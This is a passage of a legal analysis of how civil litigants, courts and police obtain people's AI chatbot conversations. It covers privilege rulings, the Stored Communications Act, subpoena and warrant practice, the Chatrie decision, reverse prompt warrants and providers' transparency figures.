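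OpenAI has sought the same information from The New York Times. In March 2026, it asked Judge Wang to order the newspaper to produce the prompts and outputs used to create an exhibit showing ChatGPT copying its articles, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Under *Tremblay* and *Concord*, OpenAI has a good claim to the prompts behind the published examples and a weaker claim to the rest.

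OpenAI also asked for Times staff's chats with its models through a tool called ChatExplorer. The Times invoked the privilege that protects journalists' work, and Wang refused to order the newspaper to produce the chats. OpenAI complained that she had protected the newspaper's private information while ordering the disclosure of similar information about people outside the case. The complaint has some merit, although a reporter's confidential source has a specific legal protection that an ordinary ChatGPT user lacks.

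A client's own chats about a case are much less protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to organize his thoughts about his defence. His lawyer had not told him to use it. The FBI seized his devices during a search of his home in November 2025, and his lawyers later identified 31 AI-generated documents they considered privileged. The government got these documents from Heppner's devices, not Anthropic, so the case did not decide when a provider must hand over a user's chats.

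Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered the documents Heppner had created with Claude, as Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) explains. The documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to others, including the government. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected the work product claim because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them.

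A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), where the plaintiff represented herself. The defendants wanted records of how she had used AI tools to prepare her case. The judge treated her chats as work product and refused to order her to produce them. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and that using it did not amount to giving her work to an opponent.

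The two rulings are easier to reconcile on confidentiality than on who must have prepared the document. Disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product generally loses its protection only when an opponent gets it or is likely to. A privacy policy that defeats privilege may therefore leave work-product protection intact. But Rakoff required a lawyer's involvement, while Rule 26(b)(3), which governs civil cases, expressly covers documents prepared by a party. A civil litigant who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone can rely on that text. Neither ruling binds other courts, though a judge might still follow *Heppner*.

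Even a successful claim of privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If the retailer's manager tells a chatbot that she noticed the excessive order before it shipped, the chat may be protected, but the supplier's lawyer can still ask her under oath when she noticed it. Ordinary business chats from before anyone expected a dispute will rarely qualify for protection.

Gibson Dunn advises people to use AI for a legal dispute only at their lawyer's direction, and to prefer business products whose terms restrict the provider's access to the data and forbid training on it. Rakoff acknowledged that a lawyer's direction might have changed the result in *Heppner*. A party that has to export thousands of chats should also ask the judge for an order under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), so that accidentally producing a privileged chat need not waive the privilege.

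## Subpoenaing a provider that is not a party to the lawsuit

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a Rule 34 request works only against a party to the lawsuit. To get records from a provider that is not a party, a litigant has to notify the other parties and serve a subpoena under Rule 45. If the provider objects in writing, normally within 14 days, it does not have to produce anything until a judge orders it to. Most companies object that a subpoena is too broad or too costly. An AI provider can also argue that the Stored Communications Act forbids it from disclosing its users' prompts and the model's responses.

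### Why a subpoena rarely reaches content

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets its users send or receive electronic messages. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. When Congress passed the Act in 1986, this could be a firm that processed a hospital's records on its own large computers. Today it could be a cloud storage provider. One company can provide both kinds of service.

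Section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids electronic communication services and remote computing services to knowingly disclose the content of users' communications. For a communication service, the ban covers content in "electronic storage", meaning temporary storage during transmission or a backup copy. For a remote computing service, it covers content the service holds for a subscriber. Both bans apply only to services offered to the public, so a company that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff cannot rely on them.

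None of the section's exceptions mentions civil lawsuits, so courts have held for two decades that a civil subpoena cannot make a covered provider disclose content. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed an email company to find out who had leaked its product plans, and a California appeal court blocked the subpoena. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California applied the Act to private messages on Facebook and MySpace. According to Colorado Lawyer, the court treated the sites as communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones.

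Suing the provider does not necessarily get around the ban. YouTube was the defendant in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), and a New York court still refused to make it produce users' private videos. Users can sue a provider that breaks the ban, so a provider has reason to object even when it does not care who wins the case.

### When a provider may disclose

| Exception in section 2702 | What the provider may disclose | Use in a civil case |
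|---|---|---|
| Consent, (b)(3) | Content, if the sender or recipient agrees; for a remote computing service, the subscriber can also agree | The main way to get content |
| Recipient, (b)(1) | Content, to the person it was meant for or that person's agent | Lets users retrieve what they received |
| Provider's own needs, (b)(5) | Content, as far as necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property | Mostly helps the provider, for example against a hacker |
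| Non-content data, (c)(6) | Account and connection data, to anyone except a government body | A subpoena can demand it |
| Government access, (b)(2) and (b)(8) | Content, to authorities with a warrant or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury | None for a private litigant |

Who can consent depends on the kind of service. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), a pager company gave a California city transcripts of a police officer's messages on a city-issued pager. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the company had broken the Act. As a communication service, it needed the consent of a sender or recipient, and the city was only the subscriber.

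An employer that asks a provider for a worker's chats could face the same problem. The employer can consent as the subscriber if the chatbot is a remote computing service, but the worker may have to consent if the chatbot is a communication service. A deployer that uses an API is in a stronger position because its own software sends the prompts, so it can claim to be both the sender and the subscriber.

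When the user has died, the estate may be able to consent to disclosure. The highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) that the Act allowed the representatives of a dead man's estate to agree to the release of his emails. This matters in lawsuits over suicides and shootings, where the most important chats often belong to someone who has died.

Consent can also come from a user's settings. According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, California's highest court held in 2018 that posts a user had made public fall within the consent exception. A chat that someone published through an open link would probably qualify too. The ruling also weakened providers' argument that the word "may" in the exceptions lets them choose whether to disclose even when an exception applies. The court held that they must obey a valid state subpoena for the public posts.

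### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

All of this assumes that the Act covers AI providers. As of spring 2026, Colorado Lawyer had identified no reported decision directly addressing whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* makes the fullest case that an exchange with an AI model is an electronic communication. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that exchanges between a browser and a website are electronic communications, although no person reads them at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text entered in web forms as content, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from either. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and Pfefferkorn argues that the model's answer plainly fits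 that definition.

Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law specialists whom Pfefferkorn quotes, reach the same conclusion from the history of the 1986 law. In their view, a prompt counts as content "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pfefferkorn adds that a federal agent relied on the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email case.

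The statute's text gives another reason to protect a chatbot's answers. Its ban on disclosure by remote computing services extends to material "created by means of computer processing" of what the subscriber sent. Congress was thinking of payrolls and statistics, but the phrase also describes a chatbot's output fairly well.

Colorado Lawyer also relies on *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), in which Google's users complained that it had passed their search queries to other websites. That case is weaker support than it looks, because the Supreme Court sent it back to the lower courts to consider whether the users had suffered an injury that let them sue, and a settlement does not establish what the Act means.

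The main objection is that a chat has only one human in it. Courts have held that running a website that customers write to does not by itself make a business a communication service. In 2005, a New York federal court held that JetBlue's online booking system did not make the airline a provider of either kind. On that reasoning, OpenAI is taking part in the conversation rather than carrying it for others. If OpenAI is also the "intended recipient" of every prompt, the consent exception would let it consent to disclosing its own users' chats, which is an odd result.

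This objection is stronger against the first category than the second. A communication service passes messages between people, which ChatGPT mostly does not do, but a remote computing service only has to store or process data that a customer sends it. Unlike JetBlue, which sold flights, an AI provider sells the processing itself. The second category also avoids an argument over whether a chat is in temporary storage or is a backup. A chat that stays in a user's history for two years is not in temporary storage, and if it is the only copy, it is not obviously a backup.

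The remote computing service category therefore fits better, but it has a condition on what the provider may do with the content.

### What training does to the protection

Under section 2702(a)(2)(B), the ban protects content that a remote computing service holds "solely" to provide storage or processing to the subscriber. The provider must also not be authorized to access the content to provide any other service. Many AI companies reserve the right to train new models on consumers' chats. If training counts as another service, those chats may lose the Act's protection.

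A murder case in San Diego has become the main test of this clause. Prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with killing his brother, Samuel, and trying to kill another man. His lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for Samuel's posts and messages from the two years before he died, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. Snap refused and Meta ignored the subpoena, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The trial judge ordered both to comply.

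In 2024, the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover the companies because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. The ruling answered a question that the California Supreme Court had left open in *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* in 2020. The appeal court still wanted the trial judge to read the material privately before the defence received any of it.

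The ruling, if applied to chatbots, would remove the Act's barrier for any provider that trains on its users' conversations. The Act's wording gives this some support, because processing has to be for "such subscriber or customer", and a company that trains on one person's chats improves a product it sells to everybody else.

Providers can reply that training serves the processing they sell and is not a separate service. They can also argue that the appeal court's reasoning would end the Act's protection for any service that uses content, which would leave few modern services protected. Email companies, for example, scan messages to block spam and viruses. An article in Lawfare criticized the ruling as sweeping and urged California's highest court to reverse it and Congress to update the Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, also filed a brief against the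 ruling. The group described the Act as resting on the principle that users can expect privacy even though providers have access to what they store. If the ruling stands, a provider outside the Act could voluntarily give content to private parties without a subpoena.

A narrower reading would distinguish access that serves the user from access that serves the provider. Filtering a customer's spam would be part of the service, but using private messages to train models or sell advertisements would not. That reading fits the word "solely" and still leaves the Act with something to protect, though it would make protection depend on each customer's terms. If two people asked the same chatbot the same question and only one had switched training off, a subpoena might reach only the chat of the person who had left it on. Business and API accounts whose contracts forbid training would have the strongest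 protection, and routine safety checks would be harder to classify.

A lawsuit from September 2026 may reveal more about access. Two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The Act's clause depends on whether the provider is *authorized* to access content, so proof that nobody authorized the reviews would strengthen the case that the Act still protects the users' chats.

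The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review Pina's case. It will decide whether the Act bars the disclosure and whether the defence had good cause for its subpoena. If it finds no good cause, it could again avoid the question about business models. In 2025, MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* reported Snap and Meta's argument that every court to address the matter had read the Act to bar civil and criminal subpoenas for "covered" communications. This argument does not address Pina's claim that these communications are not covered.

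The two sides finished their main written arguments in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a law firm's page on the case. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Until it does, the appeal ruling does not bind California trial judges, though they may find it persuasive. Under the standing order cited in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Munoz*, they may also choose to follow such a ruling where it conflicts with another appeal decision. Even a final decision would not settle the matter for a subpoena in a federal case, because federal judges can disagree with California's courts about federal law.

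### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to use the Act to keep Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations secret. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. Survivors, victims' families and the province's government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another.

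OpenAI and Altman asked to seal the chat logs in the court file, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's access to court records. She called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

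OpenAI had also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

She ordered the logs released on 8 December with narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons stay out of the release, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrower way to file them under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because the lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

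The ruling has limited bearing on subpoenas. Corley held that OpenAI, which had to justify secrecy, had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. She did not hold that ChatGPT falls outside the Act. The logs were already before the court, so she was deciding whether the public could read them, not whether a litigant could obtain them. OpenAI was also a defendant. A provider that is not a party to the dispute might argue more fully that the Act applies, and another judge would be free to accept that argument.

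The ruling still matters to litigants. A provider that resists a subpoena by claiming legal protection generally has to establish that protection, so merely citing the Act could fail in response to a subpoena too. Corley also sits in the Northern District of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and where many disputes over federal subpoenas to it would go. Lawyers will cite her ruling there, although other judges in the district do not have to follow it.

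OpenAI has not always suggested publicly that the Act protects chats. In 2025, Altman warned users that their conversations could appear as evidence in court and that OpenAI could do little about it. *Colorado Lawyer* observes that he seems not to have considered the Act.

### How providers handle civil requests

OpenAI (2026) published a procedure for civil requests on 24 April. OpenAI accepts subpoenas and court orders from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for the Northern District of California. A litigant elsewhere must "domesticate" the subpoena, which usually means asking a California court to issue a local version. The litigant then serves it on OpenAI's registered agent, CT Corporation. OpenAI does not accept service by email, fax, ordinary mail or customer support.

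Domestication is a normal requirement for a lawsuit in another state's courts, but OpenAI's policy appears stricter than the law for federal lawsuits. Under Rule 45, a subpoena comes from the court hearing the case, and a lawyer can serve it anywhere in the United States. A litigant in a New York federal case could therefore argue that a New York subpoena is valid if it names a place for compliance near OpenAI's offices. If OpenAI refuses, the litigant would normally take the dispute to the Northern District of California anyway.

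A request should name the product, the account, the types of records and the time period. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, street address or phone number alone, so the litigant should first find out which email address the person used. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses anything, where the law allows and it considers notice appropriate, which gives them a chance to object or to delete chats. Requests about users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland must go to OpenAI's Irish company.

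OpenAI may also object if a litigant seeks an opponent's data without first exhausting discovery from that opponent. Its policy is to produce only what the law permits, but the policy does not specify whether OpenAI will withhold prompts and answers.

Meta, which runs an AI assistant as well as social networks, more firmly opposes disclosing content. David Ayon-Urbano, a criminal defendant in Oregon, subpoenaed it for other people's communications. Meta's *Answering Brief on the Merits* (2026) argued that he had not properly domesticated the subpoena in California and that the Act prohibited disclosure in any event. The United States (2026) supported Meta's argument about the Act. In June, the Oregon Supreme Court (2026) declined to order production "on this record at this time", leaving the larger question open. Ayon-Urbano relied on a criminal defendant's constitutional right to obtain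 evidence, and a civil litigant has no equivalent argument.

Both companies, then, expect out-of-state litigants to go through California, and Meta's brief suggests what a provider will argue once they get there.

### The order in which to ask

A lawyer should seek chats from the user first, because the Act restricts providers and leaves users free to hand over their own chats. Rule 34 requires an opposing party to produce such chats, and a lawyer can subpoena a witness who is not a party directly under Rule 45. In the example of the retailer's purchasing agent, if a freelance programmer had used his own ChatGPT account to write the agent's instructions, the supplier's lawyer should subpoena him for the chats before approaching OpenAI.

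A deployer can be a good target for the same reason. A hospital that offers patients an AI assistant is probably not a communications provider, just as JetBlue was not, although a company whose only product is a public chatbot might be. If the hospital logged the conversations, a subpoena to it may succeed where one to the model's provider would fail, subject to medical privacy rules.

The litigant should next ask the user to sign a consent form that identifies the account and dates and expressly covers outputs, uploaded files, memories and safety flags. Consent is most useful when the user has deleted a chat that the provider still holds. If the user refuses, a judge may order them to consent, as the Kansas court did for a litigant's email in *Al Noaimi*. A judge may also order a nonparty to consent. In *Juror Number One v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeal court upheld an order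 requiring a juror to consent to Facebook's release of his posts to the trial judge.

Courts already make people sign releases for medical and tax records, and refusing to do so here would reopen the loophole that *Flagg* closed, though it is fair to object that consent under a court's threat is hardly consent. A judge should keep the release narrow. One covering three days of chats about purchasing is easy to defend, but one covering a person's entire ChatGPT history would expose much that is irrelevant to the case. The litigant should serve the signed release with a subpoena, because consent lifts the ban on disclosure but does not by itself oblige the provider to search its servers.

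If consent is unavailable, the litigant can still subpoena the provider for records that are not content.

| Record | Likely treatment if the Act applies | Best way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | Non-content | Subpoena to the provider |
| Login times and network addresses | Non-content | Subpoena to the provider |
| Time and number of requests, model version | Probably non-content | Subpoena to the provider |
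| Prompts, outputs, files, memories | Content | The user, or the user's consent |
| Chat titles | Probably content, since they describe the conversation | The user, or the user's consent |
| Safety flags | Disputed | Consent that names them |
| A deployer's system prompt | Content that the deployer sent | The deployer |
| The provider's own system prompts and change logs | Not a user's communication | Subpoena to the provider |

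A court might treat a safety flag as content because it can reveal what a prompt was about. The date OpenAI suspended an account reveals much less, so a litigant who cannot get the flags can ask for the dates of warnings and suspensions.

The provider's own documents are easy to overlook. If a chatbot began giving strange advice on a particular day, the provider's record of changes to the chatbot's system prompt may explain why without exposing any user's chats. The provider will probably claim that the prompt is a trade secret, but a judge can restrict who sees it.

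Account data can also help a litigant identify an unknown person it wants to sue. If an unknown person's agent breaks into a shop's website, the shop can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the provider early. The agent's network address may lead only to the provider's own servers, so the shop will also need something the provider can search for, such as a request number or an email address that the agent used. Government bodies cannot use the exception for non-content data in this way, even when they sue as ordinary plaintiffs, because section 2702(c)(6) excludes them.

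## How police and prosecutors get records in the United States

The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give account data to almost anyone except the government. Police and prosecutors usually have to use section 2703 of the Act, which sets the kind of legal demand they need for each kind of record.

### What each demand reaches

A subpoena takes the least effort to get. A prosecutor can issue one on behalf of a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious federal charges, and many agencies can issue their own. Under section 2703(c)(2), a subpoena can require a provider to disclose a fixed list of account details, including the customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and means of payment. These details are often enough to identify who pays for an AI account and where they logged in.

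For other non-content records, investigators need at least a court order under section 2703(d). They must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. This is a lower standard than probable cause. Such an order could cover the number of API requests a user made, the models used and the dates the provider warned or suspended the user.

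A warrant covers all of this and the content too. A federal judge in Maine can issue one to a company in California, so federal agents don't need the local paperwork that OpenAI requires from out-of-state civil litigants. The last column of the table comes from OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026).

| Record | Minimum demand under section 2703 | What OpenAI requires from US agencies |
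|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times, network addresses | Subpoena | Subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Other account records, such as request counts | Section 2703(d) order | Subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Prompts, outputs, files, memories | Sometimes only a subpoena or section 2703(d) order, with notice to the user | Warrant |
| Safety flags | Unsettled, so a warrant is safest | Not specified |

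The Act always requires a warrant for content that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older content, and for any content at a remote computing service, police can instead use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if they notify the user, and they can ask to delay the notice. Chatbots fit the remote computing category better, so under the Act alone police could read many chats without showing probable cause. In practice, the Constitution provides most of the protection that the Act's text lacks.

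A deployer's own log is often easier to get. If prosecutors suspect that a retailer used its AI purchasing agent to commit fraud, a grand jury can subpoena the transcripts from the retailer, which is not a communications provider. A corporation cannot refuse on the ground that the records incriminate it.

### Why providers demand a warrant for content

The main precedent is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Steven Warshak ran a company that sold herbal supplements, and the government suspected him of fraud. It used a subpoena and then a section 2703(d) order to get about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, and he didn't find out about either for more than a year. The federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that getting the emails this way violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The court compared an email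 provider to a post office and reasoned that police are not entitled to read a letter just because someone has handed it to the post office. It also held that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get emails this way.

Warshak still could not keep the emails out of his trial, because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but large providers applied it everywhere, and the Justice Department began seeking warrants for email content nationwide. OpenAI's rule follows the same practice. According to Pfefferkorn, xAI's policy is vaguer and calls for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

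The court in *Warshak* suggested that customers might lose their reasonable expectation of privacy if their provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails. AI providers tell users that classifiers scan their chats and that staff may read some of them. A prosecutor could argue that AI users therefore have no reasonable expectation of privacy in those chats.

### The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie*

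The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) gives users a better answer to that argument. In May 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google held a log called Location History, which recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

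On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie*, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, which holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. The Court had already refused to apply it to a week of location data from phone companies in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It refused again in *Chatrie*, although the police had looked at only two hours of data and Chatrie had switched on the location feature himself.

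Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared Location History to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably view as their own even when Google stores them. The case was about location, so lower courts do not strictly have to follow this comparison. But five justices joined the opinion, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would protect such data as the user's property.

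The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid and whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway because the officers acted in good faith. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third stages unlawful, because the officers chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

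### Does the ruling protect prompts?

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided nearly two months later, makes a ruling for users more likely. People reopen, continue, export and delete old chats, much as they do with documents. Gorsuch relied on similar facts about Location History, which Google's terms called the user's information and which Chatrie could edit, export or delete. OpenAI's terms go further by giving users ownership of the model's outputs.

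*Chatrie* also weakens the argument that training on chats removes constitutional protection. Kagan accepted that Google used location data to improve its apps, but still treated the data as the user's own. The appeal ruling in Pina's case would imply that a chat falls outside the Stored Communications Act if the provider trains on it, but the Fourth Amendment could still protect that chat. A defendant can often keep evidence out of trial if police obtained it in breach of the Fourth Amendment, but the Act provides no such remedy.

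The government can also argue that the holding covers only location data. Kagan stressed that Chatrie had not "truly shared" his movements, in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use them, whereas someone who types a question into ChatGPT does want OpenAI's system to use it. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's reasoning could extend to a person's Google searches and Amazon purchases. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that Alito thought such records still fell within the third-party doctrine. Search queries are the records most similar to prompts, so the disagreement over them matters a great deal for AI users.

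Prosecutors may also cite *Heppner*, in which Judge Rakoff found that a defendant could not reasonably expect his chats with Claude to stay confidential. That ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which is much easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. After *Chatrie*, a court would most naturally treat an ordinary chat like an email. Gmail users, like chatbot users, want the provider's software to process what they write, and Kagan named email as an example of private material.

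*Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of a 2026 conference panel, reports a warning that users of layered AI agents or third-party plug-ins might lose their expectation of privacy because so many companies may have access to the data. The panel met before the *Chatrie* decision, which rejected an "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach to protection. That ruling makes it harder to argue that users who connect a calendar plug-in lose their expectation of privacy in their whole chat history at OpenAI.

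The warning is more persuasive for the copies that other companies hold. If a user's agent orders a knife from an online shop, the shop's record of the sale is much like the bank records of the 1970s. Once an email from the agent reaches a seller, the seller can show it to the police. Investigators who cannot get a warrant for the chat may be able to reconstruct part of it by subpoenaing the companies whose tools the agent used. A user could reply that they never knew those companies were involved, which would make the sharing less voluntary.

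### The first known warrants

Police often get chats without going to the provider. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone. The officers found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), police generally need a warrant to search a phone when the owner does not consent.

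Police cannot search a suspect's phone for records if they do not know who the suspect is. In one child exploitation investigation, agents from Homeland Security Investigations knew the suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent about some harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a prompt that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had passed on ChatGPT's answer. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records in the case. The warrant was made public in October.

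The warrant identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, account credentials, session histories, network addresses and other identifying information for that month. The prompt had nothing to do with the crime, but the warrant may still be valid. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that probable cause can rest on evidence that would help the police catch an offender, and a name is such evidence.

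The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn explains that this was a conventional request because the FBI already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account. The warrant is sealed, so the public cannot see which law the FBI relied on.

### Asking who typed a prompt

The warrant to OpenAI is an early example of a reverse prompt warrant, in which investigators give the provider a prompt and ask who typed it. It resembles a geofence warrant or a reverse keyword warrant, such as one to identify everyone who searched for an address before a fire there.

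The case for such warrants is strongest when the police have no other lead and the prompt is distinctive. A question about Sherlock Holmes and Q, with a date and the model's exact reply, probably matches one account. The police would learn less about innocent people than they did in *Chatrie*, where the data showed strangers' trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The Perkins Coie panel also expected courts to look more favourably on a precise demand for chats than on a list of common search terms.

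The main objection to a prompt warrant is that the provider has to search everyone's conversations to find the right one. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant, one that lets officials search without a specific target. A court could reject even a narrow prompt warrant for the same reason. Pfefferkorn cites Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, who argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize reverse searches either. The Act's wording gives his argument some support because it refers to records about "a subscriber", not to searches for unknown subscribers.

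A warrant for a common prompt would expose far more people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If one user in a million asked how to pick a certain type of lock in a given week, the warrant would identify over 800 people, most of them locked out or curious. A search by meaning would be even more intrusive, because a program would have to classify each person's chats by topic.

State courts disagree about whether police need a warrant for a reverse keyword search. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Colorado court ruled in 2023 that they do, and a Pennsylvania court ruled in 2025 that they do not. *Chatrie* does not directly overrule the Pennsylvania decision, but it weakens that decision to the extent that it rests on users having shared their searches with Google.

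Reverse warrants can also become routine quickly. According to figures the Supreme Court cited, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it now says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An AI provider can't easily do the same, because its servers have to read each prompt, but it can delete prompts sooner or make stored ones harder to search.

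OpenAI's ability to search its chats is disputed. The agents wanted the Sherlock Holmes prompt from five months earlier, among the chats of hundreds of millions of people. In May 2025, OpenAI's witness in the New York Times case had sworn that the company could not search a large set of logs for specific content. If OpenAI found the prompt by searching across accounts, the publishers in that case would have reason to ask how, given that testimony.

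OpenAI's policy requires agencies to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which gives the company a reason to resist wider demands. The policy cannot override a valid warrant, but the company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel one. A judge could also set limits from the start by requiring an exact prompt and a short period, and by making the police return to court before they learn any names if several accounts match. These limits would meet Jackson's objection about leaving the choice to officers, but not the objection that searching everybody's chats is itself unlawful.

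Even if a defendant wins that argument and a court finds the warrant invalid, prosecutors may still be able to use the evidence. The good-faith exception usually allows this when a judge approved the warrant and officers reasonably relied on it.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI still receives few requests, but the number is growing fast. The table's figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* (three half-years), its *Trust & transparency* page (early 2026), and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. The table has no OpenAI figures for the first half of 2025. Numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure.

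| Provider and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8 (6) | 29 (18) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 (not given) | 620 (not given) | 28 (not given) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
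| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose about 18-fold in two years and nearly doubled between late 2025 and early 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of non-content requests. OpenAI does not give reasons for its refusals, but investigators who have persuaded a judge to sign a warrant have probably prepared their requests more carefully.

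The two content requests Anthropic received covered eight accounts. It also received seven preservation requests, for 29 accounts, so some investigators may have been planning to come back with a warrant. As of September 2026, the newest report listed on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* covered late 2025.

These figures understate how often governments get AI records because they leave out chats that police take from a suspect's phone and records that police get from a deployer. Anthropic encourages agencies to request records directly from its business customers where possible. Request counts are also a poor measure of scale, since a reverse warrant could count as one request even if the provider searched millions of accounts to answer it.

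National security demands are a separate category. They include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can require companies to disclose content, and national security letters, which the FBI uses to get limited information about a user's identity. US law lets companies report the number of these demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024.

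### Emergencies and gag orders

Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider give police content without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account data. *Chatrie* does not prevent these disclosures, because the Supreme Court left the usual exception for emergencies in place.

The provider decides whether to disclose data in an emergency. OpenAI takes all government requests through a single online portal. For emergency requests, it asks the agency to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process and show how the data would avert the harm. It disclosed data in one of the ten emergency cases in late 2025. Withholding data could allow harm if a threat is real, but criminals also forge these requests. In 2021, hackers posing as police reportedly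 tricked Apple and Meta into handing over customers' details.

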